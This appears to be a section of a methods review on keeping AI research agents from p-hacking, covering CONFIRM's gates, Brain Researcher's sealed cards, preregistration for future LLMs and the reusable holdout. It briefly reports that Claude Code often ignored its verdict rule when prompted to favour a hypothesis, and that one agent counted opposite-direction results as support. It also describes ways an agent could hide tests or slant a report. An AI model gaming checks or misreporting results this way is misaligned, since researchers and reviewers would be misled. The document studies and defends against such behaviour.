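Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, combine many of these safeguards in a system for brain-imaging research. One of their examples asks whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia. The system works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question into a plan in a format that software can read. The plan names the outcome, the groups, the expected direction, the control variables, the number of tests and the thresholds for passing. It also names one dataset for the first test and another for replication.
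2. Software checks that the plan is complete, computes its hash and locks it before reading any outcome data.
3. Ordinary code runs the analysis and records every number.
4. Five fixed rules, called *gates*, decide whether the result passes.
5. The language model drafts a summary. Software compares the draft with the record and discards any number that differs.
6. If the claim passes all five gates, the report may call it "confirmed". Otherwise the system withholds it and records the reason.

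| Gate | What the claim needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Search history | The effect remains significant after correction for every recorded test |
| Measured confounds | The analysis controls for any recorded difference between the groups in site, scanner or software |
| Power | The design had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect (0.3 standard deviations) |
| Stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses, normally 24, agree |
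| Replication | Each replication dataset also shows a significant effect in the predicted direction |

These are the rules for a claim about a single measurement. Claims about patterns across the whole brain have their own versions.

The search-history gate divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the largest of three counts, which are the tests the plan declared, the tests in the agent's history and the tests the code ran. If the plan declares one test but the history contains 40, the *p*-value must be no higher than 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The system withholds a claim whose history is unknown. But it cannot count earlier tests that left no trace in the history, so a user who hides them can still pass.

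An agent may revise a withheld claim, for example by adding a control variable, but it may not change the main comparison, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds. Each revision adds to the count of tests. A revision that passes has only exploratory support until the code tests it on *holdout* data, which the system keeps out of the search.

One withheld claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Different versions of a program had processed the scans, and the version was associated with the person's age, but the plan did not control for the version. The agent proposed three revisions that did. The system rejected one because it also restricted the sample to people aged 65 or over, which was not a permitted subgroup. The other two passed all the gates and then held up on the holdout data.

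### What the tests of CONFIRM show

Wei and colleagues built 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as an uncorrected search through many tests. They also collected claims that language models, and then experts, judged to be supported or unsupported by the scientific literature. The table compares CONFIRM with simpler methods on the flawed claims and on 46 claims from the literature.

| Method | Flawed claims accepted | Supported claims accepted (of 31) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
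|---|---|---|---|
| *p* < 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Fixed rule adapted from another system | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| One AI judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Panel of three AI judges | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, first two gates only | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, all five gates | 0% | 48% | 13% |

Most of the simpler methods' mistakes involved groups scanned at different sites, where a difference between scanners can look like a difference between brains. These methods accepted 79 to 100 per cent of such claims. The AI judges accepted them even though they had been shown how strongly site was associated with group.

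The researchers designed each flaw to break a requirement that CONFIRM checks, so the score of zero shows that the code applies its rules reliably, but not that the rules would catch a flaw nobody had thought of. On the claims from the literature, the full system did no better than the panel of AI judges.

The comparison also does not test the effect of locking the plans, because every method judged the same fixed plans with the same evidence. The differences come from the rules for accepting a claim. Testing the effect of the lock would require comparing agents that can change their plans with agents that cannot.

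The benchmark also does not show that the search-history gate helps, although that gate targets p-hacking most directly. Removing it from the full system let through no extra flawed claims, because other gates caught the same ones. By contrast, removing the confound gate raised the share of flawed claims accepted by 24 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues also let an agent keep revising the flawed claims for up to ten rounds, and none of the 10,716 revisions that the code ran passed. This is good evidence that repeated revision does not get flawed claims passed inside CONFIRM, where the agent cannot change the thresholds or hide its attempts.

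When the system worked from its own questions, most of them proposed by GPT-5.5, it confirmed 74 of 289 claims. The researchers then reran the fixed plans on holdout data. Of the 65 confirmed claims they could test, 16 (25%) passed all five gates again, compared with five of 144 withheld claims (3%). The label therefore helps predict which claims will pass a rerun, but "confirmed" is a strong word when most of the retested claims failed.

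Many of these failures concerned the design rather than the result. Another 22 of the 65 claims failed only the power gate. But 24 (37%) failed to replicate, which is harder to excuse, though low power may explain some of these too.

### Sealed cards in Brain Researcher

Brain Researcher records a plan on a *commitment card*, which fixes the question, the permitted alternative analyses and the criteria for success and failure. The card includes a hash computed before the analysis runs. Afterwards, a *claim card* records the conclusion, its scope, and the checks it passed and failed, so another person can audit the work without rerunning it. A human researcher approves the plan and makes the final decision on questions that are hard to turn into rules, whereas CONFIRM's gates leave less to judgement.

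Chen and colleagues offer little evidence that the cards restrain an agent. They demonstrate the sealed card on one released example. Their schizophrenia study had no sealed card because the hypotheses were in the collaborators' protocol. They label that study's record as a reconstruction made afterwards. The hash for a card they print as an illustration was stored in a version-control system, not with an independent registry. Someone who controls such a system can often rewrite its history, so an outside party should hold the dated copy.

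### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Secret trial runs don't help a researcher if the thing to be measured does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of texts. In such studies, a researcher can reword the prompt until the model gives the wanted answer. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher may try anything on current models, but then preregisters one procedure and a list of eligible future models. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts.

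They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and they took the true figure to be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the answer should be the later day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, with 100 items per question. They counted a hack as successful if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53 per cent of the time.

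| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Succeeded on the next model | Success rate of all usable combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 26% | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 27% | 24% |

The last column, counted from their published results, puts the headline figures in context. In the diary task, a prompt that had misled one model was hardly more likely than any other to mislead the next, so the protocol removed almost all the benefit of searching. In the review task, some of the benefit remained.

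Many of the remaining false results in the diary task probably come from the lenient threshold, because a fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in 31 per cent of attempts. Thomas and colleagues note that an ordinary one-sided test at the 0.05 level would require 59. If many of the hacks were luck, running the *same* model on 100 new diary entries might have exposed them as well. The researchers compared the two approaches only on detecting real effects, and both approaches did about equally well.

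They also followed their protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven hacks had worked on the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Seven cases from one pair of models are too few for a precise rate, but the result agrees with the larger comparison.

A determined researcher can slightly improve the odds that a hack succeeds. When the plan used the prompt with the strongest or most frequent past success, at least 60 per cent of hacks still failed. When it covered only one company's models, at least half failed, though some companies had few cases. Registering several plans in secret is a bigger threat. If each plan has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.73⁵, or 79 per cent. Some registries limit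 this by blocking near-duplicate plans or eventually making every plan public.

The rule for which models are eligible must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researcher can declare a model unsuitable after seeing an inconvenient result. For someone registering on a random day during the study period, the median wait for a new model was only about ten days.

The protocol works because the new model's answers are new data. It helps much less when an agent analyses an existing survey, because people have already answered the questions about immigration and welfare, and a fixed regression gives the same estimate whichever model runs it. Such a study needs new respondents, or existing answers that nobody has seen.

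### How many questions can holdout data answer?

Holdout data protect against a search only as long as the searcher learns little from them. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an agent knows none of the answers. It submits 100 sets of random guesses and sees the score of each. It then reverses every set that scored below half and answers each question by majority vote among the sets. With *k* sets and *n* questions, its expected score on this test is about

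Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*)),

where Φ(x) is again the chance that normally distributed noise falls below x standard deviations. Here that gives 60 per cent. On a new test, the agent would score 50.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) devised a defence in *The reusable holdout*. The analyst can explore one part of the data, the training set, without restriction, but can reach the holdout only through a program. For each question, the program computes the answer on both sets and compares them:

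- If the answers differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training answer. The analyst learns little about the holdout except that the two roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that an analyst cannot work out the holdout answer by searching for the exact point where the response changes.

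Suppose method B leads by nine points on the training set, and the threshold is two points. If it leads by eight on the holdout, the program will usually return nine and use none of the budget. If it leads by only three, the program will usually return a figure near three and use one unit. The budget therefore limits only the number of questions on which the program detects overfitting. In theory, the total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, while the number that use up budget can grow only roughly with the square of that size.

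This suits an AI agent, which asks many questions and can easily send them all through one program. But a careless search soon uses up the budget, because its discoveries keep failing on the holdout. The guarantee also requires enough data for the noise to be small compared with the effects of interest, which is easier to achieve with a large machine-learning test than with a survey of 31 countries.

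Every session must share one budget, or a user could open 50 sessions and get 50 budgets. Anyone with their own copy of the holdout can ignore the program. Although the method keeps each answer close to the truth, an agent could still report B's gain in arithmetic and leave out its loss in translation.

### Findings that no plan could contain

Some important results are surprises. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for crystals. He later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of quasicrystals. Someone writing a plan beforehand would have had no reason to include a test for such a pattern, so a system that reported only planned results would have left it out.

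Plans can allow for outcomes that researchers foresee. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* suggests staged plans with rules such as making a task harder if a pilot group scores above 90 per cent. For outcomes the plan doesn't cover, it recommends exploring freely, labelling the result as exploratory and then testing it in a separate preregistered study.

Brain Researcher did something close to this with TRIBE, a model that predicts how the human brain responds to sounds and images. The agent searched TRIBE's internal layers for changes in how it represents different kinds of sound. The largest change, between tools and voices, varied across sound collections, so the agent suggested following up on speech and tools instead. The researcher approved this and fixed the hypothesis and analysis before testing three new sets of 48 sounds. All three met the planned criterion. Three of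 four further collections showed the same pattern, but the corrected test was inconclusive (*p* = 0.40).

The second step matters because most discoveries from a search may fail it. When agents revised the claims that CONFIRM had withheld, 70 revisions passed every gate on the data used for the search. Wei and colleagues could test some of these on holdout data, and only 17 per cent of those tested passed again.

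New sounds for TRIBE are easy to get, but new data is harder to get in many fields. In another study, Brain Researcher tried 116 ways of predicting people's cognitive ability from brain scans. It then fixed one method and compared it with a published procedure on ten new splits of the data. The fixed method did better on all ten, but the splits used the same people as the search, so the comparison could not show whether the advantage would hold for anyone else.

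An analyst can set some data aside at the start to use as new data later, but this reduces statistical power. A test with 80 per cent power on a full dataset has only about 51 per cent power on half of it. A dataset covering 31 countries, or a single financial crisis, may be too small to split. The analyst can then look for another country or wait for the next survey, though an agent that finishes exploring in an afternoon may have to wait years for data to test what it found. If neither is possible, the finding should stay exploratory, with a multiverse analysis or an m-value to show how typical it is.

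### Fixing the verdict and the wording

Even an agent that follows its planned analysis can ignore its rule for reaching a verdict, as Claude Code often did when Alizadeh and colleagues prompted it to favour a hypothesis. CONFIRM prevents this by having code apply the rule. But an agent that writes its own rule can still choose one that is easy to satisfy. Standard thresholds for a whole field, or a rule written by someone with no stake in the result, would make this harder.

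Code can also apply a sensible rule incorrectly. One hypothesis in the schizophrenia study was that patients and controls differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over and counted every significant result as support, including those in the opposite direction. Almost every comparison therefore seemed to support the hypothesis. Brain Researcher's automated review missed the mistake, which a person found by reading the code and outputs. After correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis, and these were all the comparisons that used two of the four ways of measuring connectivity. Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of results.

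Fixing the wording is harder, but some overstatements are predictable enough to rule out in advance. Brain Researcher's guidelines match the evidence to the claims it can support:

| What the analysis found | Claim ruled out | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An association in one dataset | A causal mechanism | An exploratory association, or one limited to that dataset |
| A prediction tested within one dataset | A clinical biomarker | An internally tested prediction |
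| The same result with different ways of dividing up the brain | The result holds in other populations | The result is robust under the named conditions |

Software can flag the word "causes", but it will struggle to catch a sentence that implies causation without using the word. CONFIRM's check of its summaries has a similar limit, because it compares numbers and labels with the record. A summary could pass even if it opened with an encouraging secondary result and left the main one until the end.

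A stricter approach is to write the main sentence before the results exist, with blanks for the numbers. In the comparison of training methods, the plan could require the report to open with "Method B changed the average score by __ points, gaining on __ benchmarks and losing on __." Code would fill in the blanks, and the agent could discuss the results freely below. Every reader would see the overall result first, though the discussion could still be slanted.

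Even a fixed label can mislead when it is read without its conditions. Chen and colleagues give an example of a claim card, which reports that brain connectivity predicts behaviour, with a correlation of 0.190. After adjustment for demographics and IQ, the correlation fell to 0.105, below the required 0.133. The card lists this as a failed check and describes the claim as not robust to those adjustments, but still gives its status as "accepted". Someone who sees only the status will think the claim passed.
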